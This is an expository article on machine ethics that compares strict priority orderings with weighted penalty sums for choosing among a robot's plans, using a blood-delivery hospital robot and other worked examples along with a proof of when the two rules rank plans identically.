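# Strict priority orderings and weighted penalties in a robot's ethical choices

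## What is the robot choosing between, and by which two rules?

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that studies machines that take ethical considerations into account when choosing what to do. Much of the work is about robots that share space with people in hospitals, homes or airports. Such a robot has a job to do and conditions to respect while doing it, such as hurting nobody and keeping out of people's way. Usually it can meet all the conditions, but when it can't, it needs a rule for choosing which one to break.

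Roboticists have used two rules for choosing between options. One ranks the conditions by importance, and the most important condition on which two options differ settles the choice between them. Logicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter at which they differ. The other rule assigns a number to each condition, adds up the numbers for the conditions each option breaks, and picks the option with the smallest total.

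### Plans, values and conflicts

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that plans before it acts, which is a convenient setting for comparing the two rules. A plan is a sequence of actions the robot could carry out, such as "ask the person to move, then drive on". The setting is simplified so that only the robot acts, it knows its surroundings, and the effect of every action is certain. Each plan therefore leads to exactly one course of events from a given starting situation, and the robot can judge the plan by judging that course of events.

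A value is a condition that the course of events should satisfy. Grandi and colleagues write values in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. Most values are simple and require that something always holds, never holds, or happens at some point. The shorter workshop version of *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* gives the examples that humans must not come to harm (a "never" value) and that somebody should walk the dog (an "at some point" value). The language can also express more detailed instructions, such as closing outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather.

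Under this definition, a value need not be ethical in any serious sense, so "do not leave doors open" counts as one just as "do not harm humans" does. A plan either satisfies a value or violates it. Grandi and colleagues admit that this is a poor fit for values that a robot tends to satisfy by degrees.

The more values a robot has, the more likely it is to face a situation where no plan satisfies them all. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, even when some of the values are not moral ones. Some conflicts arise because the values contradict each other, others because of limits on what the robot can do, and others only because of the situation it is in.

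When a robot can't satisfy all its values, choosing the plan that violates the fewest ignores how much each value matters. Suppose a robot has just two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and must violate one of them. Each plan violates one value, so the two are equally good under a rule that only counts violations. Drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, Grandi and colleagues propose that some values should serve only to break ties between plans that do equally well on the important ones.

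This is why they sort values into priority levels, which are sets of values of equal rank. Level 1 holds the most important values, level 2 the next most important, and so on. A plan's violation profile lists how many values the plan violates at each level, starting with level 1. With three levels, a plan with the profile (0, 2, 1) violates no values on level 1, two on level 2 and one on level 3. The designer has to supply both the values and the levels, because neither of the two rules produces them.

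### The hospital robot

Grandi and colleagues use the example of a robot that carries blood around a hospital. It usually moves blood between storage areas, but sometimes delivers it to a surgery in progress. On its way, it finds a person blocking the corridor. It can ask the person to move and wait until they do, which delays the delivery, or it can sound a loud air-horn, which clears the path at once but annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. After either action, the robot can drive to its destination.

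For a routine delivery the robot's values stand on three levels:

- Level 1: never do anything dangerous.
- Level 2: never be annoying.
- Level 3: arrive; arrive without delay.

Grandi and colleagues call the two entries on level 3 desires or goals, meaning the robot's own task rather than the restraints on it. Once a goal has a level, the robot treats it like any other value, so the word "value" can cover goals too.

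If the corridor were empty there would be no conflict, since the robot could drive straight through and satisfy everything. With a person in the way it must violate something, and what it violates depends on the plan and on the place:

| Plan | Place | Values it violates | Violation profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | anywhere | arrive without delay | (0, 0, 1) |
| Sound the horn, then move | far from the theatre | never be annoying | (0, 1, 0) |
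| Sound the horn, then move | near the theatre | never do anything dangerous; never be annoying | (1, 1, 0) |
| Stay put | anywhere | arrive; arrive without delay | (0, 0, 2) |

Grandi and colleagues compare only asking with sounding the horn. Adding a third option, staying put, shows why level 3 has a pair of goals. A robot with the single goal "arrive without delay" would violate it equally by arriving late or never arriving, so it would have no reason to ask. Splitting the goal in two makes a late delivery better than none. This is a crude way to represent degrees of success in a model where each value is either satisfied or violated.

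Grandi and colleagues' model accounts for a delivery's urgency through a setting they call the robot's degree of morality, which determines the level at which the goals enter the list. For an urgent delivery to an ongoing surgery, the goals move up to level 2 and "never be annoying" drops to level 3, while "never do anything dangerous" stays at level 1. Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing this robot the one remaining setting, which would put the goals before safety.

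### The strict priority ordering

Under a strict priority ordering, the robot first compares two plans on level 1. If one does better there, it is the better plan, regardless of how the two compare on later levels. If they tie, the robot compares them on level 2, and if they tie again, on level 3. Plans that tie on every level are equally good.

In the routine delivery, far from the operating theatre, neither asking nor sounding the horn is dangerous, so level 1 does not settle the choice. Level 2 does, because the horn annoys people and asking does not, so the robot asks. Asking makes the blood late, but the comparison stops before level 3, where delay would count. In the urgent case, the goals are on level 2, so the delay counts against asking before annoyance is considered, and the robot sounds the horn. Next to the theatre, the horn is dangerous and asking is not, so level 1 settles the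 choice and the robot asks, even when a surgeon is waiting for the blood.

### The weighted penalty sum

Under a weighted penalty sum, each value has a weight, a number for how bad it is to violate that value. For each plan, the robot adds up the weights of all the values the plan violates, and it prefers the plan with the lowest total. The comparison has no levels at which it can stop, so several light violations can add up to more than a heavy one.

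On a routine delivery far from the operating theatre, the penalty for asking is the weight of a delay, and the penalty for sounding the horn is the weight of an annoyance. The robot chooses the action with the lower penalty. Near the theatre, the penalty for the horn also includes the weight of a danger. Most designers would choose weights that make the robot ask there, but the rule doesn't require them to. If a delay weighed more than a danger and an annoyance together, the robot would sound its horn outside the theatre. A designer who raises the weight of a delay to make the robot hurry on urgent deliveries therefore has to keep it below that total.

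### Where the rules come from

Planners for household robots have used the weighted rule before. *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, by Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, describes HATP (Human Aware Task Planner), which plans jobs for a robot and a person to do together. Its designers wanted plans that people would find socially acceptable, so they gave it social rules, each with a penalty. One rule penalizes the robot for holding food and a cleaning object at the same time, and another for putting down something that its partner then has to pick up immediately. The program adds the penalty for each violated rule to the plan's score, and lower scores are better.

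In their simulated test case, a man called Bob wants to have a drink on the sofa. His glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on the table. An existing planner without the social penalties produced a plan in which the robot leaves the bottle on the sofa for Bob to pick up, and Bob takes a small part in several jobs but finishes none. HATP gave Bob the job of getting the glass and left nearly all the work on the bottle to the robot. Unlike the bare rule in the previous section, HATP can vary its penalties with the context and counts the effort of every action as well as the penalties. It may therefore choose a plan that breaks a social rule if the plan saves enough effort. HATP did not yet run on a robot when Montreuil and colleagues wrote. In *A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot*, Alili, Alami and Montreuil (2008) report a robot carrying out a real scenario with a human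 partner.

Ranked principles arose from a different concern, certification. Regulators want evidence that an autonomous aircraft will behave acceptably, even in emergencies that the ordinary rules of the air do not cover. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, therefore gave the software controlling an unmanned aircraft a ranked list of ethical concerns for use when its normal plans run out. In one of their scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, a member of the airport staff is standing to the right, and there are only runway lights to the left. The ranking forbids, from most to least serious, collisions with manned aircraft, collisions with people, collisions with airport hardware, and damage to the aircraft itself. The software turns left. This risks two violations,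 hitting the lights and damaging the aircraft, but continuing straight risks a single violation that ranks above both.

In a second scenario, lower-ranked concerns decide the choice. The aircraft is short of fuel and has three places to land: a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines, and an empty public road. Endangering people is the gravest violation, which rules out the first field. The second field and the road both risk damage to critical infrastructure, so they tie on that concern. Of the two, only the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

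Researchers have applied both rules, or close variants of them, to one robot's decision. Alan Winfield and colleagues built small robots, one of which tries to reach a target while the others, standing in for humans, wander towards a hole. The first robot can turn the others aside by moving into their path. Its program scored each action by a weighted sum that included the distance to the target, danger to the robot and danger to the humans. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the decision in simulation so that the robot first keeps only the actions that are best for the humans, then chooses from those the actions that are best for itself. This is not quite a strict priority ordering of values, because it ranks those affected rather than principles. It puts the humans strictly before the robot, but within each group it still adds up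 scores for how severe the outcomes are.

They preferred this form partly because they could check it by model checking, in which a program works through every possible run of another program. They proved, for instance, that if the chosen action leaves a human in the hole, then so does every other available action. An order of precedence can rule out an action that is bad for the humans, however good it is for the robot. They also noted that a weighted sum can do the same if the designer picks suitable weights, as the weights in Winfield's original program did.

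Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster followed the aircraft work with a 2016 journal article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. Grandi and colleagues cite it in their workshop paper as a source of a similar ordering of values, though without a language for statements about time. Rachid Alami contributed to both lines of work, as a co-author of the HATP papers and of *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) extend the use of ranked values to a robot whose success depends partly on what other agents do. For example, a customer in a shopping centre may block a cleaning robot's way to the bins.

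The remark about suitable weights leaves open exactly when the two rules pick the same plan, and whether there are cases in which no weights will make them agree. Where they do agree, a designer needs some other reason to prefer one of them. One such reason, according to Grandi and colleagues, is that the strict ordering makes it simple to explain why the robot chose one plan over another. The workshop version adds that ease of understanding could help the public accept ethical robots. The second question is whether the strict ordering really is easier to explain, and easier for people without technical training to check.

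## How does each rule rank the robot's plans?

A robot that uses the strict priority ordering compares two plans at a time. It needs its values sorted into levels, a description of the situation it starts from, and a model of what each action changes. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Work out the course of events that each plan leads to.
2. List the values that each plan satisfies, level by level.
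3. Compare the two lists from level 1 down, and prefer the plan that does better on the first level where they don't tie.

The level where the comparison stops is the deciding level, the highest priority level on which the two plans differ.

When there are more than two plans, the robot looks for a non-dominated plan, one that no other available plan beats. There can be several such plans. Comparing two plans is quick, but searching all possible plans for a non-dominated one can take far longer.

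Step 2 still needs values in a form that a program can check, and step 3 still needs a definition of "doing better" on a level that holds several values.

### Writing values that hold over time

Grandi and colleagues represent a course of events as a row of snapshots, one before the first action and one after each action. A snapshot is the set of simple statements that are true at that moment, such as "blocked" or "delayed". Each action adds some statements and removes others, and the rest carry over. For the hospital robot, the snapshots look like this:

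| Plan | At the start | After the first action | After the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | blocked | delayed | delayed, destination |
| Horn, then move (far from the theatre) | blocked | annoyed | annoyed, destination |
| Horn, then move (near the theatre) | blocked, theatre | annoyed, dangerous, theatre | annoyed, dangerous, theatre, destination |

Values are formulas about the whole row of snapshots. The operator G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", and ¬ means "not". The value "never do anything dangerous" becomes $G\,\neg\textit{dangerous}$, or "always not dangerous". A plan satisfies it if "dangerous" appears in none of its snapshots. The plan that uses the horn near the theatre violates it because "dangerous" appears right after the first action.

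The goal of arriving is $F\,\textit{destination}$. The goal of arriving without delay is $F(\textit{destination} \wedge \neg\textit{delayed})$, which requires a single snapshot that contains "destination" and lacks "delayed". Asking does not meet this goal, because "delayed" still holds when the robot arrives. Another operator, X, means "at the next moment", so $G(\textit{opened} \rightarrow X\,\textit{closed})$ requires a robot to close a door immediately after opening it.

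(Grandi and colleagues define G from a more basic operator, U for "until", and print the definition as $\neg(\top\,U\,\varphi)$. This lacks a negation sign and would make $G\varphi$ mean "φ never holds". Their examples use the standard meaning, $\neg(\top\,U\,\neg\varphi)$.)

A formula is either true or false of a course of events, so a plan can violate a value only once. A robot that sounds its horn three times next to the theatre violates $G\,\neg\textit{dangerous}$ as much as one that sounds it once. If the number of times matters, the designer has to add a value for it, such as "never sound the horn twice". According to *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023), the model of ranked principles that Dennis and colleagues used for unmanned aircraft can track repeated violations, but it can only express values that a single action violates.

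### Inclusion and counting

Grandi and colleagues define two ways for one plan to do better than another on a level. The set of values on level $k$ is $\Omega_k$, and the subset that plan $\pi$ satisfies is $Sat(\Omega_k, \pi)$.

Under inclusion comparison, a plan does better on a level if it satisfies everything there that the other plan satisfies and at least one value more. The ordering strictly prefers $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ if there is a level $k$ such that

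$$Sat(\Omega_k,\pi_1) \subset Sat(\Omega_k,\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad Sat(\Omega_j,\pi_1) = Sat(\Omega_j,\pi_2)\ \text{ for every } j<k.$$

The sign ⊂ means that the right-hand set contains everything in the left-hand set and at least one more element. If the sets are identical on every level, the plans are equally good.

Count comparison looks only at the sizes of these sets. It strictly prefers $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ if there is a level $k$ such that

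$$|Sat(\Omega_k,\pi_1)| < |Sat(\Omega_k,\pi_2)| \quad\text{and}\quad |Sat(\Omega_j,\pi_1)| = |Sat(\Omega_j,\pi_2)|\ \text{ for every } j<k.$$

The same list of values applies to both plans, so a plan that satisfies more of them violates fewer. Count comparison therefore means reading the two violation profiles from left to right until the numbers differ.

For the hospital robot, the two comparisons always agree, because levels 1 and 2 hold one value each, and on level 3 any plan that satisfies the value of arriving without delay also satisfies the value of arriving. They could differ if level 2 held three courtesies: never be annoying, never enter a ward where patients are resting, and never block a doorway. Suppose the robot can either sound its horn, which breaks only the first courtesy, or take a detour through a ward and wait in a doorway there, which breaks the other two. Neither option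 is dangerous, so they tie on level 1.

On level 2, the horn satisfies the courtesies about wards and doorways, and the detour satisfies the one about annoyance. Neither set contains the other, so inclusion comparison cannot rank the plans. Count comparison ranks the horn higher because the horn breaks one courtesy and the detour breaks two.

Now suppose the detour doesn't involve the doorway, so that each plan breaks one courtesy. Under count comparison, the plans tie on level 2 and the robot moves down to level 3, where the horn wins because the detour makes the blood late. Under inclusion comparison, the robot moves down only if both plans break the same set of courtesies. Here the sets differ, so the robot never gets to level 3, and the plans stay incomparable however late the blood would be.

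Grandi, Lorini and Parker have an example that shows how incomparable plans differ from equally good ones. A childcare robot has one toy to share between two children, Adam and Beth. Level 1 holds two values, that Adam gets at least one toy and that Beth does. Level 2 forbids taking a toy away from somebody else, and level 3 requires the children to have the same number of toys. If the robot keeps the toy, both children have none, which satisfies equality but violates both values on level 1. Giving the toy to one child violates only one of them, so the robot gives it away. (If equality stood on level 1 instead, the robot would keep the toy.)

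That doesn't settle which child gets the toy. Giving it to Adam and giving it to Beth are equally good under count comparison and incomparable under inclusion comparison, so the robot may do either. But suppose there were a fourth level with the value "leave the floor tidy", and only giving the toy to Adam satisfied it. Under count comparison, the robot would now have to choose Adam, because a small advantage is enough to break a tie. Under inclusion comparison, it could still choose either child, because "Adam gets a toy" and "Beth gets a toy" would remain incomparable whether or not the floor was tidy.

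Count comparison never contradicts inclusion comparison and only adds rankings where inclusion gives none. If $\pi_2$ ranks higher by inclusion, then on the deciding level it satisfies every value the other plan satisfies and at least one more, so it also ranks higher by count on that level. On every higher level, the two plans satisfy the same values, so their counts are equal.

The more the designer trusts the list of values, the more those extra verdicts are worth. Counting assumes that every violation on a level is equally bad. It also depends on how the values are worded, since listing the same courtesy twice in different words doubles its influence on the count. The duplicate changes nothing under inclusion, because a plan that violates one copy also violates the other. However, inclusion can leave two plans incomparable, and a robot in a corridor still has to act. Grandi, Lorini and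 Parker note that incomparability can be useful in ethical dilemmas, but they use counting for most of their later definitions, partly to simplify the proofs.

The same ordering also works with amounts. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that has to find a route past wet floors, staff-only areas and resting patients. Each such region has a level. For each route, the planner lists the distance travelled through regions of each level, followed by the route's total length. It compares these lists entry by entry, so if every route crosses some region, it picks the route that crosses the least at the highest level it can't avoid. This handles degrees, which true-or-false formulas do not. But when two routes both have to cross a region of the same level, they rarely tie at that level. Ten centimetres less of wet floor then outweighs any detour,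 and the lower levels rarely affect the choice.

### The comparison as a program

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) implement the strict ordering with count comparison as a short C program. They want AI developers to use such checks throughout training, but the program would suit any agent that can list its candidate actions. The program reads from a table of ethical properties, which are values in the sense used here. Each property has a priority number, a test for whether an action violates it, and a mark if it is a hard constraint, meaning a rule that no other consideration may override. Larger numbers are more important, so the largest corresponds to level 1. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, non-discrimination 80, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Non-discrimination is marked as a hard constraint.

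Given two actions, the routine does the following:

1. Check whether each action violates any hard constraint. If exactly one of them does, prefer the other.
2. Otherwise, go through the priority numbers from the highest down and count the violations of each action at that number.
3. At the first number where the counts differ, prefer the action with fewer violations.
4. If the counts never differ, return 0, which stands for "underdetermined".

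In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life, which violates the property with priority 100. Lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. Neither action breaks a hard constraint, so the routine compares them at priority 100, where telling the truth has one violation and lying has none, and it prefers the lie. This works without an explicit exception such as "lying is allowed when it protects life". The lie is still recorded as a violation of truthfulness, which Drechsler and Plump consider an advantage over exceptions, since an exception would hide the violation.

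Step 1 in effect adds a single value above level 1, "break no hard constraint". This value depends on whether an action breaks any hard constraint, not on how many it breaks. If two actions each break at least one, the ordinary priorities decide between them, but Drechsler and Plump also want their framework to report in that case that no admissible action exists.

They justify hard constraints with a choice between a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience and a fair action that causes it. They argue that without the hard-constraint mark, the program might trade one effect for the other. But a strict ordering never makes such trades. With non-discrimination ranked at 80 and convenience anywhere below it, the fair action wins with or without the mark. The mark changes a decision only when the competing action has a property ranked above 80. In this table, those properties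 are protection of life and avoiding serious harm, and neither is a hard constraint. If one action saved a life by using a discriminatory criterion and the other avoided discrimination but endangered the life, the routine would choose the second. A designer who marks a rule as hard therefore has to compare it with the values at the top of the list, because it now outranks them.

The value 0 in step 4 means that the ordering does not decide between the plans. Drechsler and Plump leave the next step to another part of the system, which may ask a person, consider further properties, or choose on non-ethical grounds. They warn that an arbitrary tie-breaker inside the routine would give "a false impression of ethical certainty".

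In their table, every property has its own number, so 0 can only mean that both actions violate the same properties. If two properties share a number, 0 can also mean that each action violates a different one of them, as with Adam and Beth. A person who has to step in would want to know which case applies, and inclusion comparison would show them.

The program evaluates single actions. Some requirements concern sequences, such as bringing help within a few steps of detecting a threat to life. For these, Drechsler and Plump propose checking each property over the whole course of events and using the results in the same comparison.

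### Adding up weights

Drechsler and Plump point out that their priorities form an order and nothing more, so priority 100 is not "twice as valuable" as priority 50. In a weighted penalty sum, a weight of 100 does count for twice as much as a weight of 50. The penalty of a plan $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of value $i$, and $v_i(\pi)$ is 1 if the plan violates that value and 0 if it doesn't.

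The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between violations. If a danger weighs 6 and an annoyance weighs 3, the robot treats one danger as being as bad as two annoyances. It would accept the danger to avoid three annoyances, but not to avoid one. A designer who chooses the two weights also sets this rate, even if unintentionally.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every total by ten and leaves the order of the plans unchanged. Violations that two plans share don't affect which ranks higher, because they add the same amount to both totals. The order of the two plans therefore depends on whether the values that only the first violates have more total weight than the values that only the second violates.

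The same formula can account for degrees of violation. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) gives each norm a satisfaction number $\varphi_i$, which is zero or positive when the norm is satisfied and negative when it is violated. The size of a negative number is the severity of the violation. The penalty is the sum of the severities, each multiplied by the importance weight of its norm. The framework also has an overall score that adds up all the weighted satisfaction numbers, including the positive ones, so exceeding one norm can offset violating another. For example, if two norms each have weight 1 and the robot exceeds the safety norm by 2 but falls short of the privacy norm by 1, the score is +1 despite the privacy violation, while the penalty is 1. The weighted penalty allows one violation to outweigh another, but it gives no credit for exceeding a norm.

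*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes agents that plan under a set of written policies and incur numerical penalties for breaking them. Experts in the field of application set the penalties together with ethics specialists. The example scale runs from 1 to 3, with 3 for the most serious situations, and the planner also considers how long a plan takes to carry out. A short scale is easy for experts to use, but it limits how much more a serious violation can count than a light one. If a planner simply adds up the penalties, three of the lightest violations count as much as one of the most serious. The framework includes a refinement to prevent harm to humans, so its designers evidently did not want to rely on the penalties alone for this.

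In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) assign weights to facts about the situation and deliberately give none to the ethical principles. The program uses these weights to derive how strongly an argument based on one principle conflicts with an argument based on another. The user then sets a budget for how much conflict to overlook.

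Their program also sets the penalty for overlooking several conflicts to the weight of the heaviest one, whereas a penalty sum would add all their weights. Overlooking conflicts of weight 2 and 1 gives a penalty of 2 instead of 3, and overlooking a hundred conflicts of weight 1 still gives a penalty of only 1. So it is adding the weights, not merely using them, that lets many small violations outweigh a large one.

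### Finding the plan with the lowest total

Calculating the penalty for a given plan is easy, but finding the plan with the lowest penalty among all those the robot could carry out is harder. One method uses a solver for partial weighted MaxSAT. The solver receives a list of conditions, called clauses, and assigns values to yes-or-no variables that determine whether each clause is true. It must make every hard clause true. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver looks for the solution that maximizes the total weight of the true soft clauses. This also minimizes the total weight of the false ones, which is a weighted penalty sum.

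Juma, Hsu and McIlraith (2011), in *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, built a planner called MSPlan on this principle. The hard clauses describe the starting situation, what the actions do, and any goals the plan must achieve. Each preference becomes a soft clause. In one of their examples, a preference about delivery time has weight 10 and a preference about location has weight 5, which they say makes the first twice as important.

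MSPlan handles only preferences about the final state. That would be enough for the plans in the hospital table, since statements such as "dangerous" and "annoyed" remain in the snapshots once an action adds them, so the last snapshot shows everything that went wrong.

The solver requires a fixed number of steps, so MSPlan encodes and solves the problem for one plan length and can then try again with more steps. The solver finds the best plan of each length, but a longer plan may be better. With one step, the hospital robot can't both clear the corridor and drive on, so no plan is better than staying put, which misses both of its goals. With two steps, it can ask and then move. If all four values were soft clauses, a planner that stopped at the first length with a solution would leave the robot standing in the corridor. Juma and colleagues prove that a planner that tries every length up to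 some limit finds the best plan within that limit.

In tests on problems from a planning competition, MSPlan was consistently faster than an earlier planner based on MaxSAT. Planners that search through plans directly, guided by estimates, were generally faster than MSPlan and solved more problems.

Most solvers accept only whole numbers as weights, so in MSPlan Juma and colleagues multiply fractional weights by a power of ten, which is harmless because only ratios matter. Many solvers also require a weight for each hard clause. By the usual convention, which MSPlan follows, this weight is larger than the sum of all the soft ones, so no collection of broken preferences can outweigh a broken hard clause. With a large enough weight, a penalty sum can thus imitate one strict priority boundary between two levels.

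Grandi, Lorini and Parker decided against using weighted MaxSAT for ethical planning because they wanted a guarantee that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, could override the most important ones, such as safety.

A second method describes the ethical rules in the input language of ordinary planners. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, so that users can state soft goals and soft constraints as well as strong ones. A plan may miss a soft goal, but missing it lowers the plan's quality. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, introduced ethical rules, which express preferences among morally relevant features of a plan and can capture several ethical theories. They then showed how to translate a planning problem with such rules into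 one with soft goals.

*Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a system that grew out of this work. The user enters a planning problem and some general ethical principles, and a language model drafts ethical rules from them. The user corrects the rules, ranks them by priority, and checks the code that the language model writes for them. A translator based on a later method of Jedwabny's turns that code into a planning problem in which actions have costs, and a standard planner, Fast Downward, solves it. Because the planner works with costs, the user's priorities have to be converted into numbers before it runs.

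### The hospital robot under both rules

Give the hospital robot a weight of 6 for "never do anything dangerous", 3 for "never be annoying", and 1 for each of the two goals, "arrive" and "arrive without delay". For a routine delivery this gives:

| Plan | Violation profile | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | (0, 0, 2) | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Sound the horn far from the theatre, then move | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
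| Sound the horn near the theatre, then move | (1, 1, 0) | 6 + 3 | 9 |

The table lists the plans from best to worst, and the order is the same under both rules. The robot asks wherever it is. The two orders match because each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights on lower levels. The designer would need different weights for an urgent delivery, where the goals outrank annoyance.

The two rules reach this order in different ways. Near the theatre, the strict ordering stops at level 1, so it ignores the annoyance that the horn would cause. The weighted sum includes that annoyance, which accounts for 3 of the 9 points. The weighted sum also shows how much worse the horn is than asking, by 2 points far from the theatre and 8 near it. The strict ordering shows only which level decided the comparison, level 2 far from the theatre and level 1 near it.

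Asking beats staying put under any positive weights, and under any arrangement of the four values into levels, because it satisfies everything that staying put satisfies and also gets the blood delivered. Whether staying put beats sounding the horn depends on the weights. If the person in the corridor is wearing headphones and can't hear the robot, asking is pointless. Far from the theatre, both rules then leave the robot standing there, with a penalty of 2 against 3 for sounding the horn, and the blood never arrives. If the designer had given annoyance a weight of 1.5, the robot would still ask whenever it could, and nobody would notice a difference in ordinary use. But with the person in headphones, the weighted rule would have it sound the horn, at 1.5 against 2 for staying put, while the strict ordering would keep it waiting. Checking that the two rules pick the same best plan in one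 situation therefore isn't enough to show that they agree.

### Trading within a level but never between levels

A robot can also combine the two rules. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) give each rule their robot follows both a weight and a priority. The robot can trade off rules of the same priority by weight, but no amount of success with lower-priority rules justifies breaking a higher-priority one. As in Drechsler and Plump's program, a larger number means a higher priority.

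For each priority $z$, the robot calculates a separate penalty,

$$C_z(\pi) = \sum_{i:\,z_i = z} w_i\, n_i(\pi),$$

where $z_i$ is the priority of rule $i$ and $n_i(\pi)$ is the number of times the plan $\pi$ violates it. It compares two plans on the penalty for the highest priority, and goes to the next one down only if they tie. The language for the rules makes it possible to count violations per object. A rule against shoplifting, for example, can cost the robot one violation for each stolen item, which the true-or-false formulas of Grandi and colleagues can't do directly.

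In Kasenberg and colleagues' example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It could take the other without paying. The rule against leaving with unpaid goods has priority 1, and the rule to leave with everything the person wants has priority 0.

| What the robot does | Penalty at priority 1 (items stolen) | Penalty at priority 0 (items missing) |
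|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one item and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both items | 2 | 0 |

The table gives both rules a weight of 1, but any positive weights would give the same result because each priority has only one rule. The robot buys one item, either the glasses or the watch. The penalties are the same for both, and in the example the robot buys the glasses.

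Both rules in this comparison are special cases of the mixed rule. If all values have the same priority, each plan has a single penalty, and the mixed rule becomes a weighted penalty sum. If all weights are 1 and a plan can violate each value only once, the penalty at each priority is the number of values violated there, and the mixed rule becomes a strict priority ordering with count comparison. The designer has to specify more for the mixed rule than for either special case, because every value needs a priority and, if it shares that priority with other values, a weight set relative to theirs.

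In return, the designer can decide where trade-offs are acceptable. Suppose the hospital robot has "never do anything dangerous" on level 1 and everything else on level 2, with weights of 3 for an annoyance and 1 for each goal. Far from the theatre, asking has a penalty of 1 and sounding the horn has a penalty of 3, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designer can raise the weight of "arrive without delay" to 5. The penalty for asking is then 5, so the robot sounds the horn. Under a plain weighted sum, that weight would have to stay below 9, the combined weight of a danger and an annoyance, to keep the robot from sounding the horn near the theatre. Under the mixed rule, the weight can be any size, because near the theatre the robot rejects the horn as dangerous on level 1, before it adds up any weights on level 2.

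## When do the two rules give identical decisions?

The two rules can agree by ranking every plan in the same order, or only by picking the same plan from the options the robot has at the moment. With weights of 6, 3, 1 and 1, the weighted penalty sum ranked the hospital robot's plans in the same order as the strict priority ordering. With a weight of 1.5 for an annoyance, the rules still agreed on the best plan as long as asking could work, but they ranked the other plans differently.

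Agreement on how to rank plans is stronger than agreement on which plan to choose. Two rules that rank all plans the same way also pick the same plan from any subset of them, so a designer who has proved that the rankings match doesn't need to check individual situations. If the designer has only checked that the rules choose the same plan from a particular set of options, that check has to be repeated whenever the options change.

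The ranking question has an exact answer for count comparison and a finite list of values, each of which a plan either satisfies or violates. (Violations that come in degrees, have no upper limit or leave plans incomparable need separate treatment.)

### The condition for the same ranking

Suppose there are $m$ priority levels, with $n_k$ values on level $k$. Count comparison treats all violations on a level alike, so let every value on level $k$ have the same positive weight $w_k$. A plan with the violation profile $(a_1, \dots, a_m)$ then has the penalty

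$$C(a) = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_m a_m.$$

The two rules rank all plans in the same order if, for every level $k$ above the lowest,

$$w_k > \sum_{j>k} n_j w_j.$$

The right-hand side is the total penalty for violating every value below level $k$, so a single violation at level $k$ must carry a larger penalty than that total. Weights that meet this condition are priority-preserving. The hospital robot's weights meet it, since 3 > 1 + 1 and 6 > 3 + 1 + 1.

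To see why the condition is enough, take two plans with the profiles $a$ and $b$. Let $k$ be their deciding level, and let $a$ have fewer violations there, so that the strict ordering prefers $a$. The levels above $k$ add the same amount to both penalties. On level $k$, plan $b$ has at least one more violation than $a$, which costs it at least $w_k$. Below level $k$, plan $b$ may catch up, but the most it can save is the cost of violating everything there, which happens if $a$ violates all those values and $b$ violates none. Hence

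$$C(b) - C(a) \;\geq\; w_k - \sum_{j>k} n_j w_j \;>\; 0,$$

and the weighted rule prefers $a$ as well. If $k$ is the lowest level, the sum is empty and the difference is at least $w_m$, which is positive.

That leaves pairs of plans with no deciding level. The two plans in such a pair have identical profiles, so they tie under both rules. Grandi and colleagues point out in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* that count comparison makes any two plans comparable, so no other cases remain.

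The condition is also necessary if every profile can occur. Suppose it fails at level $k$. Let plan A violate one value on level $k$ and nothing else, and let plan B violate every value below level $k$ and nothing else. The strict ordering prefers B. A's penalty is $w_k$ and B's is $\sum_{j>k} n_j w_j$. Because the condition fails, $w_k$ is no larger than the sum, so the weighted rule either prefers A or calls a tie.

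A similar comparison shows why values on the same level need equal weights. If their weights differed, a plan that violated only a heavier value and a plan that violated only a lighter one would tie by count but not by penalty. A designer who accepts the weights breaking such ties can let them differ slightly, as long as one extra violation on a level always results in a higher penalty, whichever values on that level are violated and whatever violations occur on lower levels.

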